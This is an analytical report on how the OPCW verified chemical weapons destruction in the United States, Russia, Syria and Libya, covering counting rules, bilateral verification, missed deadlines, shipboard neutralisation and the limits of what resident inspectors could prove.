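The counting rule also affects how long inspectors must follow the material. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant neutralises 100 tonnes of agent a month for ten months. Its furnace opens at the start of the fourth month and treats the residue from 50 tonnes of agent a month.

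| Invented example | Count after neutralisation | Count after the residue is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes counted by the end of month 10 | 1,000 | 350 |
| Month in which destruction is complete | 10 | 23 |

Under the later count, inspectors would have to verify the process for another 13 months, but they might not need to live at the plant the whole time. Inspectors can still measure and sample hydrolysate in a sealed tank a month later, so occasional visits could work much as they did at storage depots.

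The US Army destroyed the VX stored at Newport, Indiana, in two steps that took place in different states. It neutralised the VX at Newport and planned to send the resulting liquid, called hydrolysate, to a commercial plant for treatment. For several years it hoped to use a DuPont plant in New Jersey, but DuPont withdrew in 2007 after local opposition. The Army then sent the hydrolysate to an incinerator in Port Arthur, Texas.

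Shipping the hydrolysate made the definition of destruction more important, because the OPCW's Part IV(A) allows destruction only at designated facilities where inspectors can verify it. If destruction ended at Newport, the trucks were carrying industrial waste to an ordinary waste plant, but if it ended in Texas, the incinerator was arguably part of the process and inspectors needed some way to follow the liquid there. They could have done much of this with tanker seals, delivery records and samples taken before burning, without a second resident team.

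The American programme's official completion date was based on when the chemical agent had been destroyed, even though some residue remained, including drained warheads at Blue Grass that were still awaiting treatment.

Moving the weapons themselves across a border raised another legal problem, because the treaty bans states from transferring chemical weapons to anyone. Austria found a small number of old munitions but had no plant to destroy them. In 2007 the Executive Council allowed Austria to send them to Germany, subject to conditions (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Ralf Trapp, who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked for the Technical Secretariat for 13 years, presents the case as a practical way to reconcile the ban on transfers with the duty to destroy.

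### Who should verify?

The United States and the Soviet Union originally expected to inspect each other's destruction plants. Their 1990 agreement provided for inspections, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations after 1991. According to GAO (1994), American agencies planned for the cost of hosting Russian teams for "continuous monitoring" of US plants. The agencies also planned to monitor destruction in Russia.

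Article IV of the Convention allowed this arrangement. The Council could limit the OPCW to complementary checks if the bilateral agreement's verification rules were consistent with the Convention's, the agreement gave enough assurance of compliance, and the two states kept the OPCW fully informed. The OPCW would also have had the right to monitor how the two states carried out the agreement.

Bilateral verification would have saved the new OPCW a great deal of staff time, and each country had a strong interest in detecting cheating by the other. But other members would have depended heavily on reports from two governments that might prefer to overlook each other's problems. That risk became more plausible later, when both countries fell behind schedule and each had a reason to be patient with the other.

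The two governments had trouble with an earlier and simpler agreement, made in 1989, to exchange data on their stockpiles and check it through visits. They completed the first phase in early 1991, exchanging general data and making three reciprocal visits. The second phase required detailed data and inspections to verify it.

Negotiators settled on a plan for the second phase in March 1993, but Russia objected, mainly to the number of inspections. The two sides reopened talks in November and signed a final plan on 14 January 1994. Each country would carry out five inspections: a trial challenge inspection, two routine inspections and two further challenge inspections. A challenge inspection is an unscheduled visit to a site where one country suspects the other of chemical weapons activity. The last inspections were due by November 1994, almost two years after governments signed the Convention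 that the exercise was meant to support.

The 1990 agreement covered inspections of destruction, but it stalled over a different issue, the conversion of former chemical weapons factories to civilian use. In March 1993 negotiators agreed on verification procedures and on how to convert the factories. The Russian government rejected the result because it wanted more freedom in converting them.

A shortage of money made the problem worse. Russia estimated that its destruction programme would cost $5 billion to $6 billion and said it needed about $1 billion from abroad. By early 1994 the United States and Germany had promised about $58 million. Russian officials told GAO that Russia could not ratify the Convention until it had received the $1 billion and the bilateral agreement was finished. Russia had already missed the agreement's December 1992 start date for destruction and had no comprehensive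 plan.

American officials had reservations too, because they suspected that Russia was still developing binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals combine to form an agent. American aid depended on Russia complying with its arms control agreements, so this suspicion also threatened the funding for destroying Russia's chemical weapons.

These setbacks mattered to the OPCW because the Preparatory Commission, which was setting it up, had assumed in its 1994 budget that Russia and the United States would begin carrying out the agreement that year. The agreement never entered into force, so the OPCW had to verify destruction in both countries itself.

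That left the OPCW responsible for about 96 per cent of the world's declared Category 1 agent. According to GAO, about a third of all OPCW inspections by the end of 2003 had taken place in the United States, mostly at destruction plants. This explains much of the strain on the organisation's staff and budget. With a working bilateral agreement, Russian inspectors might have done most of the work at American plants, with the OPCW making additional checks.

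The extra work did give the OPCW direct evidence to show all its members. If the OPCW had relied mainly on Russia for evidence about American destruction, and on the United States for evidence about Russian destruction, a breakdown in relations between the two countries could have cut off both sources at once. The OPCW's teams kept working in both countries through the political disputes of the 2010s.

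### How much access?

At Maradykovsky, the verification plan and the facility agreement were more than a year behind the treaty's normal timetable. OPCW (2007) announced only in April 2007, about seven months after the plant opened, that negotiators had settled both texts, and the Council still had to approve them. Inspectors were already verifying the stockpile by then.

The announcement does not explain the delay, which could be due to slow drafting or a dispute over access. Either way, when a plant is ready before its agreement, the OPCW can insist on better terms, but a long argument may hold up destruction that every member wants. The state has less to lose by waiting if inspectors are already working under temporary terms.

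International inspection and national law conflicted more clearly over sampling. When the US Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it set a condition that no sample collected in the United States could be sent to a laboratory abroad, in order to protect American military and commercial secrets. The agreement for Pueblo nevertheless set aside five portions of a divided sample for off-site laboratories, which would have had to be in the United States to meet the Senate's condition.

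Restricting analysis to American laboratories weakened its independence more than its technical quality. An American laboratory could follow the same methods and pass the same tests as a foreign one. But a sceptical government might have preferred a laboratory outside the inspected country, particularly if the original result was disputed.

Many early problems were more mundane. Inspectors needed two-year multiple-entry visas, agreed points of entry, flight clearance, radio frequencies and permission to use their equipment. According to Trapp, many member states had not made these arrangements when the treaty took effect. The problem affected members in general, not just those with chemical weapons. In response, the Secretariat sent diplomatic notes, visited governments and reported on progress to the annual Conference.

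Visas and flight clearances can affect inspectors' access as much as formal rules about who may enter a building. A state has a treaty right to reject an inspector it distrusts, but it could also leave the inspector's visa application unprocessed. Such a delay is harder to challenge because it can look like ordinary bureaucracy. Resident teams were less exposed to these delays than visiting teams because they crossed the border only when inspectors rotated.

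The Secretariat generally called these shortcomings implementation problems. Trapp explains that it wanted to avoid the political hostility that an accusation of non-compliance would cause. This made sense when a small government had failed to set up the right office, but it was riskier when a state might benefit from the shortcoming, because a deliberate refusal could be mistaken for an implementation problem.

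Some disagreements came from gaps the treaty's founders had left. The Preparatory Commission handed over more than 60 unresolved issues, including which former weapons development sites and commercial chemical plants states had to declare. Governments interpreted these rules differently, so inspectors could enter a type of site in one country but not in another that hadn't declared it. In 2003 the members urged the Council to settle the remaining issues quickly, but the Council had not finished by 2019. Most of these gaps concerned industry and old facilities, where the rules for access were less detailed than at destruction plants.

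In 2004 the Department of Defense told GAO that inspectors had good access to declared sites. Other US agencies and the chemical industry also described a cooperative relationship. The United States and the OPCW had resolved questions such as which parts of a declared commercial site were open to inspection. This is useful evidence that the system worked, but the Department of Defense was judging access to its own facilities, so inspectors' reports of refused requests would be a better test.

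### What followed a missed deadline?

The treaty required states to destroy their Category 1 weapons in four stages, with the last due ten years after the treaty took effect. The table shows what happened to each deadline for the two largest possessors.

| Share to be destroyed | Treaty deadline | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | April 2000 | Extended; reached in April 2003 | Met on time |
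| 20 per cent | April 2002 | Extended to April 2007 | Met on time |
| 45 per cent | April 2004 | Target later set for April 2009 | Extended to December 2007 |
| 100 per cent | April 2007 | Extended to April 2012; finished in September 2017 | Extended to April 2012; finished in July 2023 |

A state that wanted more time to meet an intermediate deadline had to apply at least 180 days before it, explain the delay, and show how it would meet the next one. An extension did not remove the later targets, so a state that fell behind had to destroy more each year to catch up.

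To extend the final deadline, a state had to apply by April 2006 with a detailed plan for the extra period. The Council would set conditions, which could include more verification and specific steps to fix the destruction programme. The state also had to report its progress at least every 90 days. The OPCW's Part IV(A) allowed only the shortest extension necessary, and "in no case" beyond 15 years after the treaty took effect. The last possible deadline was therefore 29 April 2012.

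By 2004 it was already clear that Russia might not finish destroying its stockpile by April 2012. It had destroyed only 1.1 per cent by September 2003 and had one working plant. It intended to destroy all its nerve agent at a plant still under construction at Shchuch'ye. GAO calculated that Russia would need to destroy about 9,100 tonnes a year there to meet the deadline, but the plant could destroy only about 1,700. At that rate Russia would not finish until 2027.

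The US Departments of State and Defense objected that GAO had not allowed for additional plants. They were right to raise this, because Russia eventually used seven destruction plants. It finished on 27 September 2017, according to the OPCW's announcement, ten years earlier than GAO had predicted. GAO had also expected American destruction to end in 2014, but it took nine years longer.

The United States and Russia had fallen behind for different reasons. GAO attributed the US delays to plant safety problems, environmental requirements and funding shortages. Russia lacked money and a credible plan, and depended heavily on foreign donors. Neither country had refused to destroy its weapons, so it was harder to judge what punishing them would achieve.

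Under Article XII of the treaty, the Conference could restrict the rights and privileges of a state that failed to correct a violation. In more serious cases it could recommend collective measures or refer the matter to the UN General Assembly or Security Council. But Russia and the United States both had a veto in the Security Council. The OPCW also needed their continued cooperation to get the remaining weapons destroyed.

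Member states quickly rejected using Article XII, which Trapp reports they considered politically unwise and counterproductive. They could also have amended the treaty to give the late states a new deadline, but this would have made the delay seem normal and made it harder for the Council to set special conditions for finishing the work.

After more than a year of negotiation, the Conference chose a less formal approach in December 2011. Its decision left the treaty's obligations in place and required Russia, the United States and Libya to continue destroying their weapons under OPCW verification. They also had to set a completion date and take measures to finish as early as possible.

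The decision also added political supervision. The Council would meet immediately after the April 2012 deadline, and the Director-General would report any failure to meet it. The states and the Director-General would then report regularly on progress, and the Conference would review the situation. Council members would visit the countries to see their destruction programmes.

According to Trapp, the decision uses the word "compliance" only twice, both times in its preamble. This wording let members avoid formally condemning the late states without agreeing that the deadline no longer mattered. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017) aptly describes the compromise in its subtitle as "An Informal Noncompliance Procedure."

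Iran voted against the compromise, and Trapp notes that some members had serious political and legal concerns about leniency towards states that failed to meet a fundamental obligation. Their objection was reasonable, since a small state might expect a harsher response if it kept chemical weapons for a decade after its deadline.

The argument continued after Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* quotes criticism that the American delay did not look proper for a country claiming to champion nonproliferation. Kenneth Ward, the US representative to the OPCW, told the Executive Council on 10 October 2017 that the United States was on track to meet its planned date. The United States considered itself in compliance, which is easier to defend if compliance means following the 2011 decision rather than meeting the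 treaty's 2012 deadline.

Trapp considers the decision a success and cites a legal commentary that calls it exemplary, but he co-edited that commentary, so the two judgements are not independent. The best evidence for the decision is that destruction continued, inspectors kept their access and both large possessors eventually finished. It is less clear that the decision made them finish sooner, because it contained no automatic penalty and both countries already had expensive destruction programmes under way.

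The decision also relied on the Council's practice of deciding essentially by consensus, which it followed for about its first 15 years although the treaty allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. Critics called this a "culture of deferral" because difficult matters could wait for years. For the deadlines, however, consensus-building helped produce terms that the late states would follow. A similar bargain would have been much harder to reach after disputes over chemical weapons use in Syria divided the members.

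### What could inspectors do about delay?

Inspectors had little influence over the main causes of delay. They could not pay for a plant, approve its environmental permits or repair its machinery. Much of the delay occurred before the resident teams arrived. In 2003, inspectors could verify destruction at Gorny, Russia's only working plant, but staying there longer would not have helped Russia build its plant at Shchuch'ye.

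Inspectors could show that a state destroying its weapons slowly was not necessarily being dishonest. If the stocks they counted at the depots and the amounts destroyed at the plants added up to the original declaration, destruction was late but no declared weapons were missing. Whether the state had declared all its weapons was a separate question.

The published totals for 2017 are broadly consistent. When Russia finished, the OPCW reported that states had destroyed 96.3 per cent of the 72,304 tonnes declared, which left about 2,700 tonnes. SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone*, a commentary from the Stockholm peace research institute, put American progress at about 90 per cent, which would have left about 2,800 tonnes. Nearly all the agent still awaiting destruction was therefore in the United States. The two percentages probably rest on some of the same OPCW data.

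These verified figures made it less risky for other governments to be patient with a state that was behind schedule. Otherwise, they would have had to judge whether it was having technical trouble or secretly keeping an arsenal. Because the figures settled that question, the Council could concentrate on budgets, construction and completion dates. The visits required by the 2011 decision were better suited to these matters than the work of resident inspectors, because Council members could directly question the people who ran the national programmes.

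Verification could not remove the danger of storing the weapons for longer. In 2004 GAO warned that much of Russia's stockpile would remain vulnerable to theft or diversion until Russia destroyed it. The United States had paid for better security at Shchuch'ye and Kizner, which held portable munitions filled with nerve agent. OPCW inspectors visited such depots but did not guard them, so they could discover a theft only afterwards, when they counted the munitions.

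## What happened when weapons had to be destroyed at sea or in a conflict?

The ordinary rules work for a country that can build a destruction plant and keep inspectors safe there. Syria had no destruction plant when it joined the Convention in 2013, during a civil war. Libya had one, but it broke down in February 2011, days before an uprising began. Governments and the OPCW moved chemicals abroad, checked some sites by camera and, much later, allowed destruction without the Executive Council's advance approval.

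### Shipping Syria's chemicals abroad

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to *Assad's chemical legacy*, an article in the Polish defence publication Defence24. On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council adopted decisions on eliminating the programme, and the first inspectors reached Damascus four days later. The OPCW and the United Nations then set up a joint mission with a planned staff of about 100. Many of them worked on security and logistics, so that figure can't be compared with the two or three inspectors at Pueblo's explosive unit.

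The aim was to eliminate all of Syria's chemical weapons by the middle of 2014, which left 276 days. Preparing inspections at a new destruction plant normally takes 270 days, even if the plant is already built. The Council therefore decided in November 2013 that other countries should destroy most of the chemicals.

The Convention bans states from transferring chemical weapons to anyone, which had been an obstacle even for Austria's few old munitions. The Security Council lifted this ban for Syria. A later OPCW Council decision, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), recalls that the Security Council's resolution authorised member states to acquire, transport and destroy the weapons that the OPCW's Director-General identified.

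Syria stored most of its chemicals in bulk containers, so nobody had to take shells apart before shipping the chemicals. Syrian forces drove the containers to the port of Latakia, where inspectors checked them before Danish and Norwegian cargo ships took them away. The first shipment left on 7 January 2014 and the last on 23 June, more than four months after the Council's deadline of 5 February. About 120 tonnes of isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin, were destroyed by Syria inside the country.

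Syria's chemicals were shipped abroad for destruction, so they did not make the short, closely watched journey from a depot to a nearby plant. Inspectors instead compared what Syria had declared with what arrived at the port of Latakia, and later with what reached the destruction sites. A theft on the road to Latakia should have shown up as a shortfall at the port, but inspectors would have had little chance of stopping it.

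### Neutralisation aboard the Cape Ray

The most dangerous chemicals went to the *Cape Ray*, an American cargo ship fitted with two portable neutralisation units. The crew loaded the chemicals in the Italian port of Gioia Tauro on 2 July 2014 and processed them in international waters in the Mediterranean. The cargo included about 581 tonnes of DF, the main precursor of sarin, and about 20 tonnes of sulfur mustard. The crew finished on 18 August, after 42 days.

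The ship destroyed about 14 tonnes a day, while the three American destruction plants together destroyed only 434 tonnes in all of 2021. But the ship had an easier job, because its crew pumped bulk liquid out of tanks and had no explosives or munition casings to deal with. It also did not treat its own waste.

OPCW inspectors sailed with the ship and monitored the work, which maintained the continuous presence required at an ordinary destruction plant, but without the fixed building or the long preparation. In some ways a ship was easier to inspect than a plant on land, because anything leaving it had to go over the side or wait for a port.

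The *Cape Ray* also differed from Pueblo in that one country owned the weapons and another ran the plant. At Pueblo, the United States owned the mustard, ran the equipment and supplied the cameras. On the ship, Syria had no control over the scales or the laboratory, so it could not have falsified their readings to keep some of the agent. Other governments still had reason to want international inspectors aboard, because otherwise they would have had to take the United States' word for what happened to Syria's stockpile.

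Neutralisation produced nearly 6,000 tonnes of waste, called hydrolysate. The hydrolysate from the sarin precursor went to a commercial plant in Finland, and that from the mustard to a German government-owned plant at Munster. Commercial plants in Finland, Britain and the United States destroyed other Syrian chemicals directly. In January 2016, the OPCW announced that a plant in Texas had disposed of the last of the Syrian chemicals, some cylinders of hydrogen fluoride.

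Because the process was split between countries, inspectors could not follow a weapon from arrival to final waste at a single site. They had to connect the stages using records of what each plant received and destroyed. Relying on records mattered little for the hydrolysate, which inspectors could check later, but more for precursors not yet neutralised, since a thief could still have used those to make a weapon.

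### Cameras and sealed tunnels

The Council had given inspectors 30 days to visit every site Syria declared. By late October 2013 they had visited 21 of the 23, and the other two were too dangerous to visit. Syria said it had abandoned both and moved their equipment to other declared sites, which inspectors could visit.

The OPCW checked one of these sites, near Aleppo, without going there. It announced in November 2013 that Syrian personnel had filmed the site with sealed cameras, following the inspectors' instructions, and that inspectors had confirmed when and where the footage was shot. The footage showed a dismantled, long-abandoned building with heavy battle damage, as Syria had claimed.

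Here OPCW inspectors did not go to the site and relied instead on a tamper-resistant camera operated by the inspected state. The seal made it harder to swap or edit the recording, and the location data made it harder to film a different building. But the operator still chose where to point the camera, unless the inspectors' instructions were very thorough, and a camera cannot take a chemical sample. The method was good enough for checking whether a building was in ruins, but it would have been much weaker for checking whether a barrel contained sarin or water.

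Syria had also declared 27 production facilities, including hangars and tunnels. A tunnel in a hillside is much harder to demolish completely than a factory above ground. Syria wanted to close the tunnels off, while the United States and other governments wanted them destroyed more thoroughly. In July 2014 the Council settled on razing the hangars and permanently sealing the tunnels.

Someone could in principle dig out a sealed tunnel, so the plan added remote monitoring equipment and follow-up inspections. The sensors only had to detect whether anyone had disturbed the seal, not identify a chemical or measure a quantity. The OPCW therefore accepted a barrier that it had to keep checking, which was less final than demolition. It later verified the destruction of all 27 facilities, according to a report enclosed with *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2024).

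Portable objects were harder to keep track of than tunnels. In November 2020, inspectors examined two chlorine cylinders from a 2018 attack in Douma at the site where Syria was storing them. In July 2021, Syria reported that an attack on a former production facility had destroyed both. That facility was 60 kilometres from the storage site, and the OPCW had not authorised the move. The OPCW asked for an explanation and was still waiting almost three years later, according to the report enclosed with Guterres's letter. A sensor on a tunnel door could not have helped, and a camera at the facility where the cylinders supposedly ended up would have helped only if somebody had known to watch for them.

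### Libya's interrupted destruction

Libya joined the Convention in 2004 and soon crushed more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs with bulldozers. It did not start destroying its mustard agent until October 2010, at a plant in the desert at Ruwagha. The plant had destroyed a little over half of the declared mustard when its heating unit failed in February 2011. The uprising and international sanctions then prevented repairs, and the inspectors left.

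For several months the OPCW had nobody at the site. Inspectors returned in November 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi's government, and found the remaining declared mustard still there. They could confirm this despite their absence because the plant had stopped and the mustard was still in storage.

A later inventory had therefore replaced continuous inspector presence. It could show that no declared agent was missing, but it could not have protected the stock during the fighting.

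The new authorities also declared weapons that Gaddafi's government had hidden, including several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard. The old plant was built for bulk agent and could not destroy the shells, so Libya brought in a detonation chamber with help from the United States, Germany and Canada. Libya finished destroying the bulk mustard in 2013 and the filled munitions in January 2014.

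That left several hundred tonnes of Category 2 precursors, which Libya had planned to destroy at home. The risk of theft grew as fighting resumed and Islamic State gained ground there. In July 2016 the Security Council authorised other states to take the chemicals, as it had done for Syria. A Danish ship collected about 500 tonnes from the port of Misrata at the end of August and took them to Germany. The plant at Munster finished destroying them in late 2017.

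Libya thus gave up destroying the material on its own territory twelve years after it joined the treaty. With the material gone, resident inspectors were no longer needed in the war zone. The OPCW still carried out two inspections in 2024 at former Libyan production plants that had been converted to civilian use.

### The OPCW returns to Syria

The OPCW's work in Syria continued after the declared chemicals were removed, because it never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, the new authorities invited the OPCW to look for what remained. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons program.

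The OPCW (2026) reports that it re-established a "continuous presence" in Syria in October 2025. Unlike at Pueblo, this meant keeping a mission in the country and sending teams from it to suspected sites. Inspectors did not live beside the weapons because, in most cases, nobody yet knew where the weapons were.

Reaching the sites was dangerous. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025), Fernando Arias told the Council that many of the locations were unsecured and that a third country had bombed some of them. He cited the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity, which reported in May 2025 that unexploded munitions had killed or injured more than 900 people in Syria since December 2024. Inspectors could visit a site only after military experts had checked it and the roads leading to it.

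Between March 2025 and May 2026 the OPCW visited more than 20 locations. At that rate, visiting 100 would take about six years. It could take much less time if the teams start with the most likely sites, or more if they find something that takes months to deal with.

An incident near Aleppo showed that suspected weapons could disappear in the meantime. On 10 December 2025 the OPCW wrote to the Syrian authorities about the need to leave declared and suspected sites undisturbed. In late January 2026 a team went to assess 75 undeclared cylinders that might have qualified as chemical weapons, along with storage containers for precursors. The cylinders were gone, and more than a dozen of the containers were empty. Syrian officials said that the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard. The government opened an investigation.

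If the scrapyard story is true, the cylinders may no longer be dangerous, but the OPCW could not confirm how many had been scrapped or what had been in them. The team took eight samples from the emptied containers, which might show what the containers had held. At an ordinary depot, inspectors would have had an inventory, and perhaps seals or tags, before anything was moved.

The OPCW also had to interrupt its own presence in Syria. Its staff left on 17 March 2026 because of threats in the region, according to its monthly report from May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They continued their analysis in The Hague and resumed deployments once security improved, with a team back in the field at the beginning of May.

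The Convention makes the state that owns the weapons pay for inspections, but Syria said it lacked the means to meet its obligations, so other governments paid into a trust fund instead. The fund had received €43.8 million in contributions and pledges by June 2024, and by August 2026 it covered the expected costs of the OPCW's missions for that year and the next.

### Permission to destroy weapons where they are found

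The OPCW expected to find some weapons in such poor condition that moving them would be riskier than destroying them on the spot. At one location, inspectors sampled decaying barrels buried in the soil. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from January 2026 revealed a second agent. Leaking barrels are difficult to store until a plant is ready, and they may also be difficult to guard.

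In October 2025 the Council therefore approved a faster destruction procedure for exceptional cases. Syria first consults the Secretariat and determines whether the circumstances prevent secure storage or handling and whether the weapons can be destroyed safely on site. Syria must then declare the weapons, and the Secretariat must verify the declaration. The two sides agree on a destruction plan and a verification plan, and the Secretariat verifies the destruction as it happens.

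The Council mainly gave up advance approval. Under the faster procedure, the Secretariat and Syria only have to notify the Council of the details promptly after making their arrangements. Other members can still object, but the weapons may be gone by then.

The decision kept the treaty's definition of destruction and its bans on dumping, burial and open-pit burning. It also stated that it set no precedent, presumably so that no other state could claim the same freedom.

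Destroying weapons quickly can also destroy evidence. A rocket found in a Syrian store may help a court establish who carried out an attack, but blowing it up or crushing it would end its usefulness as an exhibit. The decision requires Syria and the Secretariat to take account of the need to preserve such evidence. Photographs, samples and serial numbers can preserve some of it, but a defence lawyer may later want a test that nobody did before the rocket was destroyed.

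The OPCW was already finding weapons by the time of the May report, which described the procedure as still in preparation and said the Secretariat and Syria were discussing plans for destruction and verification.

### What inspectors found and destroyed in 2026

In May 2026 inspectors visited several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Mohammed Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, said there were more than 70 munitions, according to Defence24. He also reported ingredients for sarin.

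In June, Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July, the Council approved facility agreements for the storage sites and a detailed plan for verifying destruction at Al-Qutayfah, near Damascus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described these steps to the Security Council on 3 September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

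In August, inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched Syria's declarations and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which were empty Category 3 munitions. The OPCW had not verified the destruction of any chemical munitions from Syria since 2014.

The Council had approved the plan beforehand, so Syria apparently did not use the new emergency procedure for these bombs. It followed something close to the ordinary procedure on a much shorter timetable. The Council met on 7–10 July and the bombs were gone by the end of August, so destruction began less than eight weeks after approval, instead of the usual six months or more.

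Empty bombs were a good choice for a quick start. Workers destroyed them mechanically and had no toxic liquid to treat. Inspectors could count 42 bombs beforehand and examine the broken metal afterwards, without the gauges and laboratory tests they needed at Pueblo. A short visit was enough, and the OPCW lost little by not stationing a team there for months.

The same approach would not work as well for the newly declared nerve agent ingredient, which would need inspectors or reliable instruments on site during its destruction.

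If Katoub's count was right, at least 28 munitions from the May discovery remained to be dealt with after the 42 bombs. The American representative told the Security Council in September that inspectors were in Syria to verify the destruction of Volcano rockets as well as bombs, but Nakamitsu gave no figure for rockets. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported for the Syrian state news agency that on 24 November Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias as Director-General, again mentioned only the 42 bombs.

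Governments disagreed about what the progress meant. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia, a long-time ally of Assad, accused the Secretariat of dragging out the Syrian case for more than a decade and focusing on accusations against the former government. Russia nevertheless told the Security Council it was pleased with the Executive Council's consensus decision in July to restore the rights Syria had lost in 2021. Syria's UN ambassador complained that Israeli air strikes had halted some visits and endangered the teams.

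Inspectors were still making discoveries in early November, when they identified what they believed was equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that Dallafior said she and Syrian ministers had agreed to work faster, and that a Syrian delegation in The Hague asked for a joint timetable for completing inspections and destruction. Syria would have to set its dates before anyone knows how much is left to find. Russia and the United States missed their deadlines by years even though they could base their timetables on a declared stockpile and the capacity of their plants.

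## What did continuous presence prove, and what did it miss?

By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that states had declared. Its resident inspectors had strong evidence that the plants destroyed what they received, but could learn very little about whether states had declared everything. At least two of the eight possessor states, Libya and Syria, had made incomplete declarations.

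The plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the last declared munition, an M55 rocket, on 7 July 2023, about two weeks after the main plant at Pueblo finished. The OPCW (2023) announced the same day that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997. In its annual report for 2023, the OPCW also lists 417,833 Category 3 items as destroyed and reports 100 per cent destruction in all three categories.

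### What the 100 per cent covers

The total includes 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals that states withdrew for permitted purposes instead of destroying. It excludes a thickening agent that Russia declared and the remnants of chemical weapons in Iraq. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019), a background paper for a UN conference, describes how Iraq used concrete to encase remnants in two bunkers. Inspectors could confirm the concrete was in place, but they had no destroyed tonnage to add to the total.

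The percentage also depends on what states declare, and declarations change. In 2023 the United States filed six amendments, numbered 78 to 83, to its initial declaration. GAO put the American stockpile at 27,771 tonnes in 2004, while the OPCW's final figure is 27,769.831. The gap of about 1.2 tonnes is only 0.004 per cent of the stockpile, and corrections or permitted withdrawals could explain it.

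That gap is not evidence of diversion, but a percentage alone cannot rule diversion out. In 2011 Libya declared 517 previously hidden artillery shells and eight bombs, which together held only 1.3 tonnes of mustard agent, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022). A national total could therefore be correct to within a few thousandths of one per cent and still miss hundreds of shells, so inspectors needed the munition counts to rule out such an omission.

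The 100 per cent figure went out of date in June 2026, when Syria declared more munitions. Its foreign minister, Asaad Al-Shaibani, said that Bashar al-Assad's government had concealed them, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW's 2023 announcement was accurate only for the weapons declared by then.

### Discrepancies at the plants

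The OPCW's account of the three American plants in 2023 mentions no diversion, false reading or unresolved count. It also gives no figures for problems that inspectors found and settled.

The same report discloses more about industry. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in the year's 196 industrial inspections, but ten inspections raised issues that needed further attention. After 116 of the inspections, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Members' declarations also disagreed about 592 of the 835 larger transfers of listed chemicals between them.

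The corresponding details for destruction plants would be in inspection reports, which are confidential. Even the name of one of the eight possessor states remains confidential.

The absence of public reports is weaker evidence against small problems than against large ones. More than 2,000 inspections almost certainly included miscounts and faulty gauges, and a team that resolved one on site had little reason to publicise it. If there were a 90 per cent chance that a plant had at least one minor discrepancy, and a 5 per cent chance that the public would have heard about it if it did, hearing nothing would lower the 90 per cent only to 89.5.

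A large diversion would be harder to keep quiet. The treaty requires the Secretariat to tell the Executive Council about doubts over compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned, and some Council members would have had a political interest in making an accusation public. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a large diversion was 10 per cent beforehand, and that there was a 50 per cent chance that inspectors would notice it and the news would get out. If no news got out, the chance that a large diversion had happened would fall to about 5 per cent. That is some reassurance, but it is limited because inspectors could have missed a diversion.

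The OPCW does publish serious doubts about Syria. By May 2026 it had issued 152 monthly reports on the Syrian programme, but because the Council had specifically ordered them.

### Three claims in one

The statement that states destroyed their chemical weapons combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | What resident inspectors could add |
|---|---|---|
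| The plants destroyed the weapons they received | Counts, footage, process readings, laboratory tests, scrap metal | Most of the evidence |
| The whole declared stock reached the plants | Depot inventories, seals, shipping records | A second count on arrival |
| The declaration was complete | Documents, interviews, intelligence, visits to undeclared sites | Very little |

The evidence is strongest for what happened inside the plants, because several independent checks overlapped there. Inspectors also tracked much of the leftover material. In 2023 the OPCW verified the destruction of hydrolysate from Blue Grass at a commercial waste plant in Port Arthur, Texas, and of rocket motors at Anniston, Alabama. The remaining doubt is mostly about amounts of agent small enough to fall within the measurement error, or a few munitions with a substitute filling.

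Inspectors relied more on depot visits to show that the whole declared stock reached the plants. In 2023, four inspections at the last two American depots took 72 inspector-days and confirmed that the depots were empty. An empty depot proves only that the weapons left, so inspectors also needed the count at the plant to match.

Inspectors first counted a stockpile after the state had declared it, so even a perfect match between their counts and the state's records couldn't show that the declaration was complete. A state could have hidden 500 shells and declared only the rest, and every later count would have agreed with its records.

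A resident team is poorly placed to discover undeclared weapons, because it sees only the weapons that the state sends to the plant. A state that declares no weapons gets no resident team. Burma (Myanmar) joined the Convention in 2015 and declared no weapons or production facilities. The U.S. Department of State considers it in breach for failing to declare a mustard programme from the 1980s, and is concerned that weapons may remain at a site near Tonbo. In September 2020 American officials showed their Burmese counterparts photographs and plans of the site, but the talks stopped after the military coup of February 2021.

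The treaty's main tool for such cases is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand in another member's territory. Only a three-quarters majority of the Council can block it. Yet no member had requested one by September 2019, according to the OPCW, and none did in 2023.

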